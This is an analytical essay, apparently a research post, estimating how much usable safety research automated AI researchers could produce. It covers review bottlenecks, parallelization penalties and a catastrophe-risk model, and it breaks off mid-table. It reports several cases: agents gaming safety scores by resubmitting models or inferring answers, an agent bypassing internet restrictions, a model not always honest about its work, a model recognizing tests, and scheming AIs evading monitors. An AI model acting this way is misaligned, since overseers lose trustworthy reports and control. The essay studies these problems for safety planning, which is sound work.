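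Reviewers usually judge a piece of work partly by what they know about the people behind it. Somebody checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and also ask who wrote and reviewed it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because he doubts that the suspect could have invented it. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove very little. Researchers usually trust human colleagues because they have reason to think those colleagues are trying to get things right. They have less reason to think this of an AI, so they would have to check the same paper more closely if an AI had written it.

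### What people can check

How much closer depends on the research. Carlsmith distinguishes work with a clear metric, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual work.

When research has a clear metric, an evaluator only has to check whether a number improved. Much capability research has such a metric, and so does some safety research, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tests.

Ordinary empirical science takes more judgment to evaluate, because evaluators must decide whether an experiment was good, whether the explanation fits the other data, and what it predicts. Scientists have a fairly strong record of settling such questions, because new experiments and mathematical checks keep correcting their mistakes. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is of this kind, such as the finding that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. This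 research is easier than biology in some respects, because researchers can examine and alter any part of a model and their experiments run at computer speed.

Conceptual work deals with questions that people can't settle by experiment or proof before they have to act on the answer, so they can only think and argue about them. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are examples, and people in those fields have disagreed for a very long time. Carlsmith's category depends on how people can check an idea, not on how hard it was to think of. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual work in this sense because physicists could test it. Conceptual alignment research includes theories of what makes something an agent, descriptions of dangers that don't exist yet, and safety cases, which are overall arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

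### The review limit

A simple model shows what this does to the budget:

usable labor = the smaller of (AI output) and (human reviewers × the output each can check)

Suppose 1,000 people review the AIs' safety research, and each can check ten times as much as they could produce. Together they can check the work of 10,000 researcher-equivalents. The illustration has 50,000 researcher-equivalents working on safety, so people can use a fifth of the output, or 15,000 researcher-years over 18 months. That matches the earlier guess, but these numbers are guesses too, so the match doesn't confirm it. One thousand reviewers would be about two thirds more people than today's whole technical safety field.

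When the limit applies, extra AI labor adds no usable research. A developer that gave safety 1 percent of its compute would have 10,000 researcher-equivalents and could use all of them. One that met the AI Futures Project's 25 percent floor would have 250,000 but could still use only 10,000. A three-month pause with the whole capability workforce moved to safety would yield 2,500 usable researcher-years instead of 137,500. If 3,000 of the company's human capability researchers became reviewers and checked at the same rate, the pause would yield 10,000.

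The limit on checking also spreads useful work more evenly over time, because a thousand people can check about as much in the first month as in the last. If the AI workforce grows 25-fold a year, 81 percent of the total labor comes in the last six months, but only about 40 percent of the usable labor does.

But a reviewer won't check every kind of research at the same rate. The next table uses made-up rates for Carlsmith's three kinds, and a made-up mix of them.

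| Research | Share of all the work | Researcher-equivalents one person can check | Reviewers needed per 1,000 researcher-equivalents of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a clear metric | 40% | 100 | 4 |
| Ordinary empirical science | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| Conceptual | 10% | 1 | 100 |

Checking the work of 1,000 researcher-equivalents in this mix takes 154 reviewers, so 1,000 reviewers could check the work of about 6,500. Conceptual work is a tenth of the output but takes about two thirds of the reviewers' time.

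### Review at a software company

Software companies have already run into something like this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for approval. By April 2026 it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

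The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. The share that got automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

On these figures, the number of pull requests that got a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. That is roughly what the model predicts if each person can do only so much careful checking. But the company kept merging about the same share of pull requests, so a growing amount of code that nobody had read closely went into its products. A company under pressure will probably rely on more work than the formula counts as usable.

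This doesn't seem to have hurt the company so far. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss many defects and maintenance problems.

In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Studies disagree about how much extra work AI code makes for reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He et al. found no increase in review rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging.

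All of this evidence concerns software, where automated tests catch many mistakes and a company can often undo a bad change quickly. A wrong conclusion about whether an AI is scheming might cause no visible trouble until it was too late to correct. But a safety finding may be short even if thousands of failed experiments went into it, and a reviewer who can rerun the decisive experiment doesn't need to read about the others. For findings like that, ten to one may be too pessimistic.

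### Letting AIs do the checking

If trusted AIs do part of the checking, each human reviewer can cover more work. If the AIs do half the checking, 1,000 people can cover the work of 20,000 researcher-equivalents. If they do 80 percent, the same people can cover 50,000, which is everything the safety AIs in the illustration produce.

The checkers have to come from the same workforce, but checking wouldn't use much of it. If checking takes a tenth as much labor as producing, about 3,600 of the 50,000 would check results alongside the 1,000 people. The other 46,400 would do research that people could use. Watching AIs for dangerous behavior also takes computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20 percent to what the watched AIs need, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. At that rate, the chips that run 50,000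 researcher-equivalents could run about 41,700 with monitoring.

The harder problem is finding checkers that people have reason to trust. A copy of the AI that did the research will tend to have the same blind spots, and if the original is scheming, the copy probably is too. An older model may be easier to trust but worse at finding mistakes. Carlsmith doubts that dividing up the checking, or having AIs debate the answer in front of human judges, will always work. For example, he doesn't think a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate new string theory research that way. But he thinks the first automated alignment researchers will be easier to check than a superintelligence, since they only need to match top human experts.

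AI checkers would probably help least with conceptual work. In the table's example, if they checked everything else, people could spend all their time on conceptual research, but the limit would rise only from 6,500 to 10,000 researcher-equivalents.

Carlsmith's main reason for optimism is that AIs doing empirical research could help people find better ways to check conceptual research. He suggests experiments in which the researchers already know the answer:

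- They could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reproduce them.
- They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them at first can find them with AI help.
- They could ask AIs to forecast events that happened after their training data ends.

Methods that did well on such tests would deserve more trust on questions without a known answer, but it is unclear how much more, because the test questions might be easier in some way that nobody noticed. Carlsmith expects that making superintelligence safe will take a lot of new conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that getting to AIs as good as the top human alignment researchers won't require much. If he is right, people could get that far mainly with research they are fairly good at checking.

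He also takes some comfort from commercial incentives. Companies that want AIs to do capability research or cure cancer must be able to tell good work from bad, so they will spend heavily on learning to judge it. But a company that misjudges a safety case may not get another try, whereas misjudging capability research usually just wastes a training run. Companies might also leave biology and other sciences until late in the takeoff, when there is little time to apply the lessons to safety.

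### Checking a sample

The review limit assumes that people must check every result they use. Carlsmith points out that they could instead let the AIs keep working, look at results as they arrive, and step in only when they find a problem.

If AIs produce 50,000 findings and people check 1,000 of them at random without finding anything wrong, the checkers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of the findings, or about 150, are faulty. Safety researchers could probably tolerate that many honest mistakes, since other sciences manage with higher error rates. But if a scheming AI chose where to put the errors, 150 would be far too many, because a single false assurance about the next model could cause a disaster.

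The value of sampling depends on whether the AI is scheming. Carlsmith thinks the first AIs capable of expert-level alignment research may well not be, especially if they arrive soon and resemble current models, which he thinks are quite unlikely to be scheming. He also doubts that alignment research requires an AI with long-term goals of its own. Even if the first capable AIs would scheme by default, developers might detect and prevent it with help from weaker AIs.

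If that fails too, developers could try to get safety research out of AIs they suspect of scheming, while blocking their opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith finds this scary and thinks developers should look for a different plan first, such as slowing down. If they do it at all, he wants them to stop once they have learned enough to rule out scheming. They would have to judge each result on its own merits, which is more feasible for empirical than conceptual research, and check it more carefully. If each reviewer could check only twice as much work as they could produce, the review limit would fall from 10,000 researcher-equivalents to 2,000.

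Carlsmith concludes that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He gives no probability, and he calls failure on any of these fronts worryingly plausible.

### Safe and known to be safe

AI research can be sound and still be of little use if people can't tell that it is sound. Suppose two developers have the same test results, the same records and equally good reviewers, but one developer's AIs are scheming and the other's are honest. The trusted fraction is the same for both, because it depends on the evidence people have. If it is a fifth, the developer with honest AIs leaves four fifths of its good research unused, because it follows a rule that would protect it if its AIs were scheming.

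People can sometimes trust a result without trusting the AI that helped produce it. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified it. Exame points out that this verification covers one piece of mathematics and doesn't make the model safe for other uses. Safety teams probably won't have much research that a program can check so completely.

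Security fixes, too, can work without outsiders having enough evidence to rely on them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations said they had not verified the fixes. The patches may work, but outsiders deciding how far to trust research done on those systems would have to take OpenAI's word that they do.

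### When distrust removes the best workers

A developer that loses confidence in its controls may have to stop using its best AIs. This happened to OpenAI on September 20, 2026, when an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

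The stop on tool use is the important part for the labor supply. An AI that can't run code or start experiments can still suggest ideas and comment on drafts, but it can't do most of a researcher's job. The pause covered only the most capable models, so OpenAI could still have used weaker ones.

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The 11 days seem to be counted from the incident, and OpenAI decided on the wider pause somewhat later, so most of the work may have stopped for less time. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

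AI agents helped end the pause. OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. People can check that kind of safety work fairly easily, because they can see whether an escape succeeded.

Eleven days is 2 percent of an 18-month takeoff. If a similar pause stopped all the safety work in the illustration, it would reduce the total by about 1,500 researcher-years on average, or about 7,000 if it came in the last 11 days and the workforce was growing 25-fold a year. When review limits the pace of the work, though, a short pause might make almost no difference, because the reviewers would have a backlog to work through.

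Such pauses may become common. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops. The company had already stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters after the attack on Hugging Face in July. It said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

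A developer may also decide not to use a new model. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), OpenAI called off the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was reportedly better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help but was not always honest about what it had done. A safety team would get more research from such a model, but would have to check each report more carefully. Developers also hold models back internally. Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), a decision separate from any rule that would limit AI research to older models.

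The plan to do most safety research during a pause relies on reassigning AIs that had been doing capability research. A developer that paused because it no longer trusted those AIs could not use them for safety research. If the older models it still trusted could do only a tenth as much work, a three-month pause would supply 13,750 researcher-years instead of 137,500, even before accounting for the review limit.

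The developer would do better to pause while it still trusted its best AIs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar in November 2026, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He wants developers to agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models' behavior better. The AIs below that level could help improve the monitoring, provided they are good enough at research and people can check their work.

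## How much progress the labor buys

Even research that people can trust and check is subject to the parallelization penalty, so progress doesn't grow in proportion to the labor behind it. Takeoff models express the penalty as an exponent:

effective labor = N^λ

N is the number of researchers working at once, and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, so 100 times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast. At λ = 0.7 they make progress about 25 times as fast, and at λ = 0.4 only about 6 times as fast.

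In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden set λ to 0.6 for AI software research in general, which means 100 times as many researchers would make progress 16 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include the same exponent in their model but leave estimating it to future work. Neither paper looks at safety research separately, so the λ for safety research could be quite different.

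In the illustration, 50,000 researcher-equivalents work on safety, 83 times as many as today's 604 technical safety staff. At λ = 0.6 they make progress 14 times as fast, so an 18-month takeoff brings about 21 years of progress at today's pace, compared with 124 if there were no penalty. If people can use only a fifth of the labor, the takeoff brings about 8 years of progress, a reduction of about three fifths.

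The penalty also makes time more valuable than labor. Doubling the length of the period doubles the progress, but doubling the workforce raises it by only about half. If a three-month pause multiplied safety labor by 11, each month of the pause would produce about as much safety research as 4 ordinary months, not 11.

### Do alignment researchers stack?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, argues that adding alignment researchers doesn't make up for having less time. If he is right, ten people working side by side can't replace one person working ten times as long.

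In a pessimistic toy model, solving alignment requires a researcher to follow the right research path for 30 years, building up an understanding that others can't easily take over. One path in a thousand leads to a solution, and nobody can tell which until the end. If 604 researchers follow different paths, the chance that at least one has picked a good path is 45 percent. With 3,300 researchers, it is 96 percent. But the solution still takes 30 years, so an 18-month takeoff ends when everybody is 5 percent of the way along.

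AI researchers might escape this problem because they could think faster than people as well as outnumber them. A 30-year path takes two years at 15 times human speed, the figure from Finnveden's calculation, and about seven months at Greenblatt's 50 times. Davidson and Houlden therefore model speed separately from numbers. In their model, with a fixed amount of compute for experiments, 30 times as many researchers speed up progress 2.8 times, while researchers who think 30 times as fast speed it up 5.5 times.

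The next table shows how much progress the same 50,000 researcher-equivalents would make in 18 months if they were run as fewer, faster copies. It measures progress in years at the field's present pace and applies the penalty only to the number of copies.

| λ | 50,000 at human speed | 3,300 at 15 times human speed | 1,000 at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 124 | 124 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 74 | 107 |
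| 0.6 | 21 | 63 | 101 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 45 | 92 |

The choice of λ changes the estimated progress by a factor of 14 if the copies run at human speed, but it hardly matters if they run at 50 times human speed, because a thousand copies are not many more than the 604 people who do the work today.

Copying also weakens the assumption that nobody can take over someone else's understanding. A human apprentice may need years to learn what a senior researcher knows, but a developer could make a thousand copies of an AI that was ten years along a promising path, and each would continue from that point. This helps only if somebody can recognize a promising path before it ends.

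The table also assumes that the AIs never have to wait. If three of the 30 years are spent waiting for training runs and other experiments, the path takes 4.8 years at 15 times human speed, 3.5 years at 50 times, and at least three years at any speed. Theoretical work, which may be the hardest to divide among many researchers, could therefore gain the most from fast thinking, if AIs can do it well.

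Today's agents also have trouble sustaining a line of work. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel improved their average best score on one optimization task by only 1.2 percent over the second half of their budget. If an AI stops having new ideas after a few days, making it think 15 times as fast helps little.

Soares's argument also applies more to some safety research than to the rest. The post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* suggests that people write detailed proposals now for AIs to carry out later, an approach it says suits highly parallel research better than very sequential research. Its examples of work to hand over include building test environments and having thousands of agents attack a model to find its weaknesses. A hundred agents looking for different weaknesses get in each other's way much less than a hundred looking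 for the same missing idea.

### What happens when developers add agents

Experiments with groups of AI agents show diminishing returns at much smaller sizes than the illustration's 50,000. When agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) worked separately on the same task and only the best attempt counted, 20 agents achieved between 60 and 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 did. Cooperating teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised a team's score by 1.27 percent, about twice as much as when the agents worked separately.

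In other experiments, extra agents sometimes added nothing. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the largest team was never the best, and on one task the two smallest teams beat the default team of nine. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, but not on nanochat-autoresearch, the task closest to AI research.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the scores of AI research agents:

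score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

N is the number of agents, t is the time they have, and the Greek letters are constants. Once N is large, going from 10,000 agents to 100,000 raises g by no more than going from 1,000 to 10,000. At large enough N, returns to labor therefore diminish faster than they would under any fixed λ above zero. But returns to time diminish in the same way, so the formula gives less support to the idea that time is worth more than labor.

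Each of these tests has a fixed task, and several have a maximum score. A research field, however, can assign extra workers to different problems. The λ for safety research as a whole should therefore be higher than these results suggest if safety consists of many separate problems, and closer to these results if everything depends on one problem.

At the other extreme, about ten thousand agents running at once produced OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026). Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on and carried insights between groups. Nobody tried it with a single agent, so it isn't clear how much the additional agents contributed.

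### Experiments need chips too

A fixed supply of chips for experiments adds to the penalty. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to research labor and half to experiment compute. With λ = 0.6, 100 times as many researchers would then make progress only about 4 times as fast.

Whether more labor can make up for missing chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one with the other. If it is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, so a company with plenty of AI researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips by designing better or smaller experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage eventually holds back progress however many researchers there are. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, the boundary between these two cases.

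Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. One version of their model counts the total compute available for research and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. The other counts how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew. This version gives −0.10, which isn't possible in theory but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

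The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio they took from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate also depends on how they calculate the price of compute. A different method lowered it to 0.89, which would make labor and compute mild complements.

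Safety research probably includes both cases. An AI can test a way to make models less sycophantic on a small model in half an hour, so more ideas and better experiment design can produce a lot of progress. But testing whether the newest model is scheming requires running that model, perhaps on long tasks. If a developer gave safety teams many AI researchers but only small models to study, it would probably get much more of the first kind of research than the second.

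### Which research speeds up first

Safety progress also matters relative to capability progress. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts which research fields AI will speed up tenfold first. It compares five safety fields (interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control and dangerous-capability evaluations) with five capability fields (pretraining algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding and training efficiency). Scalable oversight means supervising AIs that are better than their supervisors at the task, and scaffolding is the software that lets a model act as an agent.

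Each field gets a score from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors, and higher scores mean AI should speed up the field more easily. The table averages the scores over the five fields on each side.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether work succeeded | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labor rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
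| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger from scheming AIs | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capability research scores higher than safety research, mainly because its results are easier to check and it depends more on engineering. Safety's biggest advantage is needing less compute. The weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to close the gap, with the other weights unchanged. Scores also vary a lot within each side. In safety, alignment theory scores 4.04 and dangerous-capability evaluations score 5.93, which is higher than the 5.37 for pretraining algorithms, a capability field.

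The forecast took about a week to make. Its author combined personal judgments with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to get the scores, and says the result is sensitive to uncertain weights. The scores also leave out how well the work divides among many researchers. If Soares is right about alignment, this omission makes the forecast too favorable to safety.

A commenter objected that AIs capable of automating research may well not be scheming, and that the forecast should treat scheming and non-scheming AIs separately. The author replied that removing scheming wouldn't change the conclusion. Recomputing the averages without that factor supports the reply, since the gap shrinks only from 1.24 points to 0.94.

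The same commenter thought capability research would get harder to measure as AIs improve. Once an AI can do most week-long tasks, a developer has to wait weeks to see whether a change has made it better, or find a quicker test that predicts the result. The commenter thought safety researchers could learn more from tasks lasting minutes or hours. The commenter made exceptions for pretraining, which already has a good quick measure, and for efficiency research, where the AI's abilities stay the same.

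Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, thinks the measurement problem is worse for alignment than for capabilities. A model can't fake the ability to solve a problem, but it can behave well because it knows it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of its Mythos model, in which measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it recognized a test in 29 percent of transcripts, although it said so in only about 1 percent. Automated researchers who try to raise a safety score under those conditions may produce a model that is better at recognizing tests.

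### What automated safety researchers have done

The strongest results so far come from problems where progress can be scored. In the Anthropic experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a small, weak model supervised the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. The score was the percentage of a performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 100 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Nine Claude agents recovered 97 percent of the gap, while two people who spent a week tuning four existing methods recovered 23 percent.

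The experiment also showed one way to reduce the duplication behind the parallelization penalty. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different vague research direction, the team of agents improved faster and reached a higher score. Without those directions, the agents quickly converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own answers.

The methods did not always work in new settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding data, but a second worked only on the mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the idea badly.

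Some agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit, and infer the correct answer from whether the score went up. On the coding data, agents could run the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They conclude that the main bottleneck will move from having ideas and running experiments to designing tests that agents can't game.

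*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 shared their results and tried to improve a small open model's scores on several safety tests. The agents had up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one GPU. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

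The agents improved all ten scores. The leading methods also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average.

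Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test their ideas and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, which suggests that it's hard to get a training method right on the first try. The people might have done much better with the same 48 hours.

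Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a developer would do in an intelligence explosion. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated behavior audit to 65 percent, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 percent. The audit covered only the ten problems, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally well aligned overall.

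The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues report no methods that came from cheating, and they expect a more determined AI to be harder to catch.

They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Harder alignment failures may show up only when an AI works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them, and half-hour experiments would no longer be enough. This reasoning contradicts the commenter on the ten-field forecast.

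Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each question went to one agent, which had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions.

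The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started in directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed their ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Other AIs reviewed drafts and found many of the problems the authors later raised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software failed in nearly all the same ways.

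The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. But the agents in both studies ran on the same model, Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the kind of task. Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs also finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, so more AI labor wouldn't have helped them.

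Open-ended questions could limit total progress even if they are a small part of safety research. Suppose they make up a tenth of the work, and AI doesn't speed them up at all. Then safety research can't go more than ten times as fast as today, however many agents work on the other nine tenths, and an 18-month takeoff brings at most 15 years of progress. If all of today's safety researchers moved to that tenth, it would have about ten times as many people and, at λ = 0.6, progress about four times as fast. The limit would rise to about 60 years, but the researchers who moved could no longer review the agents' results.

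## From safety labor to catastrophe risk

Twenty-one years of safety progress in 18 months could be far more than needed or far too little, depending on how much safety work each level of capability requires. That amount probably changes as AI improves.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt calls this requirement a safety tax, meaning how much developers must invest in safety, relative to capabilities, to stay safe at a given level of capability. He expects the tax to be low for AI about as smart as people. Such an AI would struggle to build up power independently, because a secret rival laboratory would need many chips and a large organization that nobody noticed. If it tried to steer its own developer instead, it would have to deceive staff who were watching for such attempts. He thinks the tax peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent and then falls, because by the time AI is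 strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will probably have worked out most of the theory and practice of supervising smarter minds.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the middle stretch is also when capability research is most likely to outrun safety research. Before it, every field still advances at roughly human speed, and after it, AIs can automate whichever fields people choose. During it, AI may have automated only some fields, probably starting with those that have clear metrics. He isn't very confident in any of this. One reader doubted that the tax would fall so reliably, and gave only a 30 to 40 percent chance that a superintelligence trying to do what its developers want would reason well about philosophical questions by default.

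If Cotton-Barratt is right, the most dangerous period begins just after top-expert-dominating AI arrives, so a budget that stops at that point leaves it out. Most models that quantify the risk stop there too.

### How the model works

Li Gan wrote four linked papers in October and November 2026 that estimate the probability of catastrophe from safety work. He defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the papers' shared model, which covers the 18 months from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI and measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1.

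The developer's compute doubles every six months. Half goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The speed of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute spent on it, so four times the compute doubles the speed. Progress also speeds up as the AIs improve, and by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as it did at the start. As a result, the developer takes 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three months to cover the second.

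Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows every month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)).

When a developer spends the usual 5 percent of its compute on safety, half of its learning needs no dedicated compute. For instance, staff learn by watching the models that customers use. The other half needs compute and has diminishing returns. If the developer moved all its compute to safety, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

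The hazard, or chance of catastrophe per month, then follows from capability, speed and knowledge:

hazard = (danger per month at this capability + danger per step × speed) × e^(−S)

The danger per month comes from using a model of that capability, since each month gives it more chances to act against its developers. The danger per step comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves them and takes about eight months at the usual share.

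Slowing down adds months of danger at each level without changing the total danger from moving between levels, so it helps only if people learn something in the meantime. When Gan sets the productivity of safety research to zero, compute floors that lengthen the period from 18 to 30 months raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on the models used for AI research raises it by 17.

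### Where the numbers come from

Most of the risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals. In its worked example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A government that capped each company's risk could reduce this to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China. The group says that with three frontier companies, the cap would be about 1 percent a month for each. These numbers, like the 1.5-year takeoff, are only examples. The group says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

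The 1 percent can be reconstructed from the formula for the probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. A 40 percent probability corresponds to an H of 0.51, which is 0.95 percent a month for each company if spread evenly over three companies and 18 months. If the cap slowed the companies enough to stretch the period to 30 months, the average would have to be 0.57 percent to give the same probability.

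Under the proposal, independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk a company will run over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The group admits that a limit of 1 percent a month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate. Even so, the group thinks companies might find the limit very hard to meet while AI is changing so quickly. It also worries that companies would lobby the assessors, and that a monthly limit would reward keeping near-term risk low but not research that would reduce risk later.

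Gan also needs a number for the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. He gets it by treating the 40 percent outcome as the result of a 12-month pause on the first day, with the safety share still at 5 percent and the compute stock frozen. For the pause to cut H from 1.39 to 0.51, a month of safety research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. Gan calls this interpretation a modeling assumption. The model can't give evidence that safety research works, because the productivity number comes from a guess about how much a regulation would help.

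Other people's guesses about the risk are lower than 75 percent. Gan cites the Samotsvety forecasting group, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher said 5 to 10 percent. He therefore treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also reports results for 25 percent.

### What more researcher-years would buy

The model can be combined with the illustration's million researcher-equivalents. The table applies Gan's equations to the safety shares discussed earlier. Capability research keeps half the compute in every row, so any extra safety compute comes from compute that would otherwise serve customers. Gan published the 75 and 58 percent figures, and the others are calculated from his equations.

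| Safety share | Researcher-years in the illustration | Times the danger halves in 18 months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 1.3 | 92% |
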